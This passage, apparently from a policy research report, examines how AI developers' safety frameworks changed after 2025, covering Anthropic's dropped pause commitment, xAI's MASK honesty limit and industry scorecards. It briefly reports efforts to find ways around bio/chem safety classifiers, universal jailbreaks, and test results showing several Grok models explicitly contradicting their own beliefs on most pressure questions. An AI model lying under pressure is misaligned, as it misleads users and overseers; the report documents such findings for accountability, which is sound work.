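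| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Narrower threshold for automated research; fully unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff |

### A promise with an "if" in it

The original policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 dealt mainly with chemical and biological attacks by people with modest money and expertise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described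 the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

In a post about the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped this design would speed up work on safeguards by making staff treat them as a condition of launching a model. It had also hoped that other developers would adopt similar policies, and that when a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic could use the evidence to persuade rivals and governments to act too.

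Anthropic expected to need that help. It left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, and thought a single company probably could not achieve some of the protections it had in mind, such as stopping foreign states from misusing its models. The pause commitment therefore covered safeguards that Anthropic had not yet specified and might never be able to build alone.

The company also decided for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and it loosened its testing rules while Biden was still president. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits to several small breaches of the policy's first version. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Version 2.0 doubled the time between comprehensive rounds to six months. Anthropic said the old schedule had made teams favour frequent tests over thorough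 ones.

### ASL-3 in May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' prompts and Claude's answers and block dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Other ASL-3 measures protect the model's weights from theft. In October 2024, Anthropic said it planned to require more than one person to approve privileged access to the weights, allow only approved software on staff computers, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders.

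Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, but no American law required the spending, and Anthropic was not sure that its own policy did. By its account, its models had clearly approached the thresholds without definitely passing them, and it had applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Four months after the revocation, Anthropic was adding protections because its models had become more capable, which is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of federal regulation kept its safeguards in place. It may also have been held to them by its earlier commitments. It had been promising such safeguards for more than a year and had described them in detail before the election, so releasing Opus 4 without them would have been an obvious breach. The European Union's duties for AI developers were also less than three months from taking effect.

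Eight days before the release that required it to meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic made the standard's security requirement easier to meet. ASL-3 had never required protection against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 extended this exception to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably bypasses the safeguards, was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees would be capable of stealing the model. But a single employee who leaked the weights could give everyone a copy without safeguards.

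An earlier change also made it less likely that the policy would delay Opus 4's release. Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, so an ASL-3 model would have required tests for ASL-4. Anthropic dropped this promise in version 2.1 of the policy on 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before Opus 4 came out. It said that dangerous abilities do not fall into neat levels.

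### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separated what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promised to maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 protections, but its most demanding standards for future models became recommendations.

Once AI can do or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong case that even attackers backed by leading states could not steal or misuse its models. The developer should also show that no insider, including its chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic says of its recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It notes that the research organisation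 RAND considers its own highest standard for protecting model weights currently impossible to meet, and thinks meeting it will probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for itself that it grades publicly but does not regard as binding. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed the goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the results of several months of paid outside testing. Other goals were easier, such as launching ambitious security projects. By April, Anthropic had launched them and replaced that goal with more detailed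 ones. The policy discourages the company from lowering a goal just because it cannot reach it, but does not forbid this.

Every three to six months Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report. Unlike a model card, it covers all the models Anthropic has released and its most important internal ones. Anthropic has to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm, and its protections relate to one another, and why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If it thinks AI is imposing a high risk across the industry and goes ahead partly because competitors would anyway, it has to disclose that. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees meant to keep the company to its mission, must then approve the report.

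The policy still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that have crossed the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or until it loses its lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own safeguards are as good.

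Neither rule covers a close race with a careless rival, when a promise to pause would be hardest to keep. OpenAI's competitor clause allows it to lower its safeguards in that case. Anthropic gives itself no such explicit permission, but it no longer promises to pause. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated that the company remains free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" it.

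### Whether Risk Reports are a fair exchange

Critics of version 3.0 focused on the dropped pause commitment. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West describes the old policy as a pledge to stop building AI tools if Anthropic believed it could not control them. The technology news site Futurism suggested that Anthropic might be following OpenAI, which began with a commitment to transparency but later took billions from Microsoft and closed off its technology.

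Anthropic argues that the new policy gives people more useful information than the old thresholds did. By February 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not establish that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they end. The old policy required the company to decide from this kind of evidence whether a model had crossed a threshold, while the new one lets it explain the uncertainty in a Risk Report.

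The August 2026 report gives outsiders plenty to examine. In one chapter, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims about the danger that its models might pursue harmful aims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as a sudden change in abilities as models grow.

METR, which had access to an unredacted version, examined the chapter on automated research and disagreed with part of it. The relevant threshold is crossed when the pace of AI progress doubles and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase. In the policy's hypothetical example, if a year of progress at the normal rate would multiply the effective scale of training by nine, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81. Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived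 from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

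Simply stating that no model had crossed the threshold would have concealed how close the decision was. The policy did not yet require this review either. It requires outside review only when a heavily redacted report covers a highly capable model, or when the trust asks for one, and Anthropic had not said that any of its models qualified.

The public still has to take a lot on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers speed up. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions. METR also can't make the company stop, so the new information protects people only if governments, employees or Anthropic's own leaders act on it.

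### Competition, measurement, Washington and the Pentagon

Anthropic's leaders mostly attributed the change to competition. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, pointed to competitors' progress and told TIME, as quoted by Futurism, that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The policy gives a fuller argument that if careful developers stop, careless ones will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose their chance to do safety research on the best models.

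The timing supports this only in part. Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023 and when it added safeguards in May 2025. It also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, "has not yet arisen", so the pause commitment had not yet made it fall behind its competitors. Hermle and Leicht had forecast in 2024 that companies would discard safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment sooner than that, because it expected the commitment to become inconvenient.

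By early 2026 that expectation was reasonable. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's first threshold for automated AI research, but that this was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. That statement is better evidence than an explanation written to defend the rewrite, because Anthropic published it while the old policy was still in force. The company had made similar complaints about the science of testing in October 2024, when federal regulation was still a real possibility.

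The pause commitment may have made the measurement problem worse. Holden Karnofsky had described pressure to find models harmless and so avoid a slowdown, and the more ambiguous the tests were, the more easily that pressure could influence the conclusions. His account is more credible because it reflects badly on his own company. It is also consistent with Anthropic's decision to narrow its security requirement before Opus 4, although in that case the company changed the safeguard rather than its assessment of the model.

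Ambiguous tests are still a poor reason for dropping the promise. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause whenever it couldn't make a strong case that a model was safe, so that uncertainty would lead to a pause. It did something similar in May 2025, when it added safeguards because it was unsure about a threshold. By 2026 the safeguards for the next levels were far more expensive and perhaps impossible. Competition explains better than ambiguity why Anthropic would no longer accept the consequences of stopping, though ambiguity does explain why it gave up on precise thresholds.

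Anthropic lists an "anti-regulatory political climate" among its reasons for restructuring its Responsible Scaling Policy, along with ambiguous thresholds and safeguards that are too difficult for one company to implement alone. It also wrote that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain traction at the federal level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not cite the political climate when they revised their frameworks in 2025.

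This supports a different explanation from the one in which companies adopt safeguards to avoid regulation. Anthropic says it had expected governments to hold its rivals to similar standards and to help with protections it couldn't build alone, and that without that help it saw little point in pausing by itself. If so, the federal retreat would have weakened the pause commitment by making competition harder to escape. A company that had stopped fearing regulation would have a motive to give the same flattering explanation, but the policy's original design lends Anthropic's version some support because it relied on government help from the start. Anthropic's complaint also covers the period before Trump's return, since it wrote that governments had moved slowly for three years, and Biden was president for nearly two of them.

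State and European law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment either. Anthropic had a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, so it could rewrite its voluntary policy more freely.

At the same time, the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military uses of Claude, and some observers suspected a connection. The evidence for one is weak. The dispute was over what customers could do with Claude, and dropping the promise to pause would not have satisfied the Pentagon. Anthropic had dated one of its new roadmap goals 19 February, five days before the new policy took effect, and a complete rewrite with a new reporting system must have taken much longer to prepare. Anthropic then kept the two military limits that the government most wanted removed, despite serious consequences.

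In the most plausible sequence, Anthropic's models first approached thresholds that required safeguards the company could not build alone, which turned a pause from a distant possibility into a likely one. Competition made the company unwilling to pause, and without federal action it had no prospect that its rivals would have to pause as well.

### A threshold met and a release paused

Anthropic adjusted the threshold for automated research twice after February. In July 2026, a week before the date used for the assessment in its August Risk Report, it specified that the threshold would not be met if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress was far faster than it would have been without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that steady progress might just stay steady. But the change made the threshold harder to cross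 when the company was already close to it. Anthropic still had some reason to define the problem narrowly, even after dropping its pause commitment.

Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. Zinner compared the amendment with earlier drafts. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic had stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. The company based its new judgement on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. The day before the amendment, it had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

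Karnofsky's account would predict this, since such a declaration no longer led automatically to a pause. But Anthropic had another reason to be candid, because companies can face legal liability for misleading investors. The consequences are also unclear, because the rules on compulsory review and delay apply to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic had based its declaration on a trend without naming a model that qualified. It said it was still evaluating the implications.

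At the end of October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as showing that Anthropic would host outside evaluators on its own initiative but would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A month later, the company acted alone. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. This reasoning was similar to that behind the promise it had dropped in February.

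The pause is narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Suspending general release does not by itself prevent Anthropic from building stronger models or using them for its own research, where the danger of runaway self-improvement lies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for a slower pace under new laws. He says Anthropic's voluntary steps demonstrate that it believes in the principles behind those laws. Anthropic's motives for the pause are harder to infer than its motives for the safeguards of May 2025, because the pause came while the company was campaigning for legislation and after federal pressure on AI developers had returned.

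## Companies that published their first safety frameworks after the revocation

While OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were revising their safety frameworks, other companies were publishing their first. They had promised in Seoul to do so by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation. A company that had made the promise only to placate the Biden administration could have let the deadline pass. Some signatories did, but most of the American ones published something.

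### Who kept the Seoul promise

Four companies later joined the sixteen original signatories. METR counted twelve companies with frameworks in March 2025 and found the same twelve when it updated its comparison in December. The table combines AGORA's list of the original signatories with the index in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Follow-through | American companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
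| Framework before the revocation | Anthropic, Google, Magic, OpenAI | Naver (South Korea) |
| First framework or draft in early 2025 | Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, xAI | Cohere (Canada), G42 (United Arab Emirates) |
| Related document only | IBM | Samsung (South Korea) |
| No framework by December 2025 | Inflection | 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu (China), Mistral (France), Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) |

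Five of the seven American companies that had no safety framework at the time of the revocation later published one, compared with two of the eight companies from other countries. If the drop in federal pressure had been decisive, the American companies should have been less likely to publish than the others. The comparison is rough, because the American companies were also mostly larger and more closely watched.

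Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) applied a stricter standard and reported that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave none of them a grade above B-. The ten included Meta and xAI, which had both published documents. It also found every company's risk thresholds vague, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft.

No company joined METR's list of twelve companies between March and December, so the deadline probably prompted much of the publishing, even though companies that missed it faced no penalty.

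### xAI's placeholders

xAI (2025) dated its first draft 10 February, the day of the deadline. It listed tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking skill, but gave the limit for each as "X%", followed by an example. For a test of practical virology the example was 15%, at a time when expert virologists averaged 22.1% and the best language models scored 35.4%. That would have been a demanding limit, because xAI wrote that its safeguards were adequate only if Grok scored within the thresholds. But the company left the choice of tests and limits to a later version. In a second draft ten days later, xAI (2025) still used placeholders.

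The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". This excluded Grok 3, which xAI released a week later, and several models after it. In a training data disclosure attached to its December framework, xAI (2025) said that Grok 4, Grok 4 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1 had begun training around September 2024. Of the models in that disclosure, the draft would have covered only Grok 4.1, released in November 2025.

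xAI had promised an updated version within three months. It missed that deadline too, as Dataconomy reported, and published the full framework on 20 August, six months after the Paris summit. In this version xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. xAI kept the virology test but set no limit for it.

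Other passages were weaker than in the February draft. In the draft, xAI said it would immediately notify law enforcement of an imminent catastrophe, but in August it said only that it might do so if it thought this warranted. It also removed the sentence saying that safeguards were adequate only if benchmark results were within the thresholds. It kept a clause saying the expected benefits of a particular type of release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified.

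xAI's August framework did describe some real precautions. The company had worked with SecureBio, NIST and others to identify the steps in making a biological weapon that its models should not help with, and it used filters to block questions about those steps. xAI was therefore still taking advice on biological risks from a federal agency, NIST, seven months after the revocation.

### The 50% honesty rule

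MASK measures whether a model's statements match its apparent beliefs in situations that reward lying. Testers record the model's answer in such a situation, then ask about the same matter in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

About a week after adopting the 50% limit, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the score without mentioning the limit. The company wrote that the result did not raise "serious concerns" because it had designed the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It suggested that the score might be partly due to its safety training, which taught the model to answer any request that did not show clear intent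 to do something prohibited.

This explanation is weak because the framework made no exception for coding models. In the same model card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general chat, and said this was why it ran most of the tests it had run on Grok 4. Gallagher argues that loss of control may be a greater danger with a model that carries out tasks on its own. xAI could have relied on the clause about benefits outweighing risks, which might cover a coding model as a "type of release", but it did not. Drew reported that the release violated the policy.

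*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, posted about two weeks after the framework came out, criticizes the rule on the grounds that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. Even if that is right, xAI had chosen both the test and the limit, and had suggested 50% as an example in February.

| Model | Date | Dishonesty rate | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 43% | None |
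| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27% on a modified test | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | 0.67% on a regraded test | None |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.90% on a regraded test | None |

Like the coding model, Grok 4 Fast exceeded the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a page for its cloud customers, gives the model's two scores, one of which is 13 points too high. Grok 4.1 passed narrowly in both modes, based on scores reported in The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) that it had measured safety in line with its framework. Grok 4.1's score of 49% might mean that xAI had adjusted the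 model until it passed, but it could also be chance.

xAI kept both limits when it revised the framework on 30 December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It now stated that the document complied with that law, so the honesty limit gained legal force that it had lacked when xAI exceeded it. The law also changed how xAI defined a catastrophe. In August it had focused on events that killed more than 100 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. In December it adopted the law's definition, which covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

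xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a dishonesty rate of 27% in single-agent mode, much lower than the previous model's rate. xAI did not report a score for the mode in which several agents work together, because the test interfered with the agents' instructions.

On 30 June 2026 xAI (2026) dropped both numerical limits. It now promises to release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and refers to risk tiers without publishing numbers for them. Two weeks later SpaceXAI described the MASK score as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". By then it was using a regraded version of the test that does not count obvious role-play as lying. The correction is reasonable, but the low scores for Grok 4.5 and for Grok 4.6, in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), are therefore not comparable with the earlier ones.

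xAI did not need to drop the limits to release its models. Grok 4.20 had passed the honesty test easily, and Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of dangerous chemistry questions, which would probably have satisfied the one-in-20 rule. Competition is therefore a poor explanation for this change. The new framework follows the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, so xAI may simply have rewritten it to match. It may also have wanted to avoid publishing a number that a regulator could hold it to.

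The 2026 version was stronger in other respects. xAI added to the risks it covers the possibility that people might use its models for large-scale manipulation. In 2025, xAI promised security good enough to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. The new security goal also covers insiders and state-sponsored attackers.

### Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia

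In its first framework, Meta made a firmer promise than xAI. It wrote "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not reduce the danger. The promise covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model would reach the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios Meta had listed, for example by helping a small group with little skill carry out complex laboratory work. If a rival's model already gave the same help, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the scenario. The definition could therefore work much like a competitor clause, although Meta did not write it as one.

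Meta's promise to stop was still in place when METR quoted it in December 2025. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Meta kept the promise on paper for at least ten months after the revocation and weakened it around the same time as Anthropic. This delay is more consistent with competitive pressure than with a direct response to the revocation, though the White House was still promising light regulation for most of that time.

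Meta still rose from sixth to fourth place in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). xAI's fall from fourth to seventh accounts for one of those places. A company can also improve other safety practices while weakening its promise to pause.

The next table shows how METR classified the American newcomers in December 2025.

| Company | Main risks covered | Conditions for halting release | Conditions for halting development |
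|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Yes | No |
| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, discrimination | No | Yes |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | Yes | No |

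Microsoft sorts dangerous abilities into four levels, from low to critical. A model counts as high-risk, for example, if it gives meaningful help to someone with a general scientific education who wants to build a known chemical or biological weapon. Amazon sets a single critical threshold for each risk and promises "appropriate safeguards" for a model that crosses it. Nvidia's assessment depends on a model's abilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts. It also covers large-scale unlawful discrimination, which the new administration had left out of its AI order.

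These classifications describe what companies wrote, and METR's reading of the documents can change. After March, METR newly credited xAI with conditions for halting release and Nvidia with conditions for halting development. It added xAI based on the full framework the company had since published, although xAI had exceeded that framework's honesty limit within about a week. METR lists no update to Nvidia's document, so it probably read the same text differently.

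### Motives for publishing and effects on releases

The new frameworks count against the simplest version of the threat explanation, in which companies abandon their promises as soon as Washington stops pressing them. They are much weaker evidence that the companies believed in the safeguards. The companies had promised the frameworks to two foreign governments while Biden was president, and had nine months to prepare. By the time Trump revoked the order, much of the drafting was probably done, and arriving in Paris with nothing would have been embarrassing, which is a mild form of lock-in. A framework also takes little effort to write, so a company worried about competitors had little reason to skip it. Those that sold AI in Europe would face binding duties there within six months anyway. Under nearly every explanation, we would expect most of these companies to publish, so the frameworks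 give little reason to prefer one explanation over another.

xAI's full framework is slightly more informative because the company published it after the Paris deadline had passed and the White House had released its AI Action Plan. American pressure can hardly have been the reason. But European duties for AI developers had begun 18 days earlier, so xAI may have been responding to those.

The beliefs of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, do not seem to have been enough to ensure safeguards at the company. Musk has for years called AI an existential threat and campaigned for stricter regulation, as Fortune (2025) pointed out when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. Yet xAI was six months late with a complete framework, and then released a model that broke one of the framework's two numerical rules.

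There is no good public evidence that any of the frameworks first published in 2025 stopped or delayed a release. Meta released Llama 4 about two months after its framework came out. A framework can still be useful if staff add protections before a model gets close to a threshold, but outsiders would rarely see this. xAI's honesty limit was unusual because anyone could compare it with a published score. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft decide whether a model has crossed a threshold largely by judging for themselves how much it would help an attacker, so a breach would be much harder to detect.

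## Company scorecards before and after the revocation

Most of the disputed cases so far became known because a journalist, campaigner or rival noticed something wrong, so they may not be typical. A scorecard, by contrast, rates every company on the same questions. If the revocation weakened voluntary safeguards in general, scores should have fallen after January 2025. A proper test would rate the same companies on the same questions before and after that date, and three scorecards come close to this.

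### A baseline from the last weeks of the Biden administration

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the White House commitments on public evidence up to 31 December 2024, 20 days before the revocation. They turned the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original text. The pledge to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. Two authors independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

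The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest with 13%. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI got the point for reporting safety evaluations. Even while the Biden order was in force, there was no public evidence that most signatories were meeting large parts of their pledges.

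Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. The paper also gives this average as 23%. The difference is entirely due to Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed tables but is listed in the text among 11 companies with zero. The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated audio and images, partly because companies that generated neither got the points automatically.

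The study can serve as a baseline because the wording of the pledges has not changed and the authors published their criteria, scores and reasons. Anyone could ask the same 30 questions again. But the authors counted only what companies had disclosed, and apart from the pledge to publish reports, the companies had not promised to disclose anything. A zero for weight security may mean that a company's security was poor or only that it disclosed nothing about it. There are also no scores from before July 2023, so a company that had always tested its models gets the same point as one that started testing in response to the White House.

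Some points also depended on the federal government. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on safety practices because they belonged to a consortium run by the federal AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the same institute. A federal decision to end these arrangements could have lowered the scores even if the companies were still willing to take part.

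Nobody appears to have repeated the full study. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) did revisit the area where companies had scored worst, and found that 8 of 13 developers now disclosed how they prevent the theft of model weights. Only six of the 13 had been in the earlier study, and some companies disclosed their measures because the researchers asked. The increase is therefore weak evidence about the revocation's effect, but it suggests that some of the earlier zeros went to companies that had safeguards but hadn't disclosed them.

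### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index. For each edition, a panel of outside experts reads the evidence on each company and grades the company in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance.

The Future of Life Institute published its first scorecard on 11 December 2024, and United Nations University reported that Anthropic led with a C. Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu got D+ or lower, and Meta failed, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. A year later, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D. The leading American companies' grades rose during the first year of the federal retreat, but the institute had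 also changed the grading panel and added companies, so the rise may partly reflect different graders.

The two most recent editions are easier to compare because the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) kept all 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition. It added two, on military use and on companies' responses to serious incidents.

| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, December 2025 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
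|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C+ | C |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | F | D- |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – | F |

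Both editions came out after the revocation, so they can show only whether standards kept slipping afterward. The scores of the three top companies hardly changed. OpenAI's grade dropped over a difference of 0.03 points, and the institute still lists it as a C+ in one part of the text.

Differences this small could come from the panel alone. Six of the eight reviewers stayed on, and one new reviewer joined. Each reviewer decides how to weigh the indicators, and not everyone grades every area. If four people grade an area and one is replaced by someone who is a full grade stricter, the company's grade in that area falls by 0.25 points and its overall score by about 0.04, which is more than OpenAI lost.

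The larger changes at Meta and xAI could also reflect whether each company answered the institute's survey, which is meant to fill gaps in the public evidence. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026, while Meta answered in 2026 but not in 2025. Answering can raise a company's score because it gives reviewers more to credit and because participation is itself an indicator.

The institute's politics affect the scores more directly. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. Another covers the company's position on AI safety laws, and in December 2025 the institute advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to lobby less against such laws in the states. A company that welcomed the federal retreat could therefore lose marks without changing any of its safeguards. One of the reviewers, Sneha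 Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer rejected OpenAI's defence of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. The institute publishes the evidence it gives the panel but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

### Weaker pause pledges in fuller frameworks

In July 2026, the institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally. This finding is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new texts. All four changes came after the revocation, as the threat explanation predicts, but they were spread over more than a year. Google softened its wording within weeks of the revocation, while Meta's promise was still in place in December 2025.

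Reviewers pointed to competition. They said "all the developers" had rules that companies need not apply strictly if competitors do not follow similar practices. The institute also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option to slow or pause development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. All three did so on the condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on verifiable terms. A developer worried only about American regulation would have little reason to set that condition.

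Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the months in which it dropped its pause commitment, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. Reviewers credited Anthropic for detailed definitions and provisions for outside review, and Meta for its analysis of how people might misuse its models. One reviewer nevertheless thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Because the grade is an average, it can rise even when a company drops its most demanding commitment. The competition explanation predicts roughly this pattern, with companies producing more documentation and making fewer commitments that could delay a release.

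The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, although some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The timing suggests that the deadlines were a cause. However, the institute had also begun giving reviewers a summary of new state laws alongside the European code of practice for AI developers, which may have made the reviewers more alert to material written for regulators.

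Wan and colleagues draw a more specific link between the European code and Google's framework, which now covers harmful manipulation, a risk the code also names. One of the transparency index's leaders helped to write that code. Google attributed the addition to its own research, and the two explanations could both be true. Mistral doesn't fit the legal explanation well. It is based in France and has signed the European code, but it had no safety framework when the institute graded it, and it came last.

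### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they make public about how they build a model, what it can do, and how people use it. Only some of this information concerns safety. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025.

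The five large American developers in all three editions followed the same path.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average | 38 | 50 | 38 |

(Wan and colleagues also print 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only the scores in the table fit their published average.)

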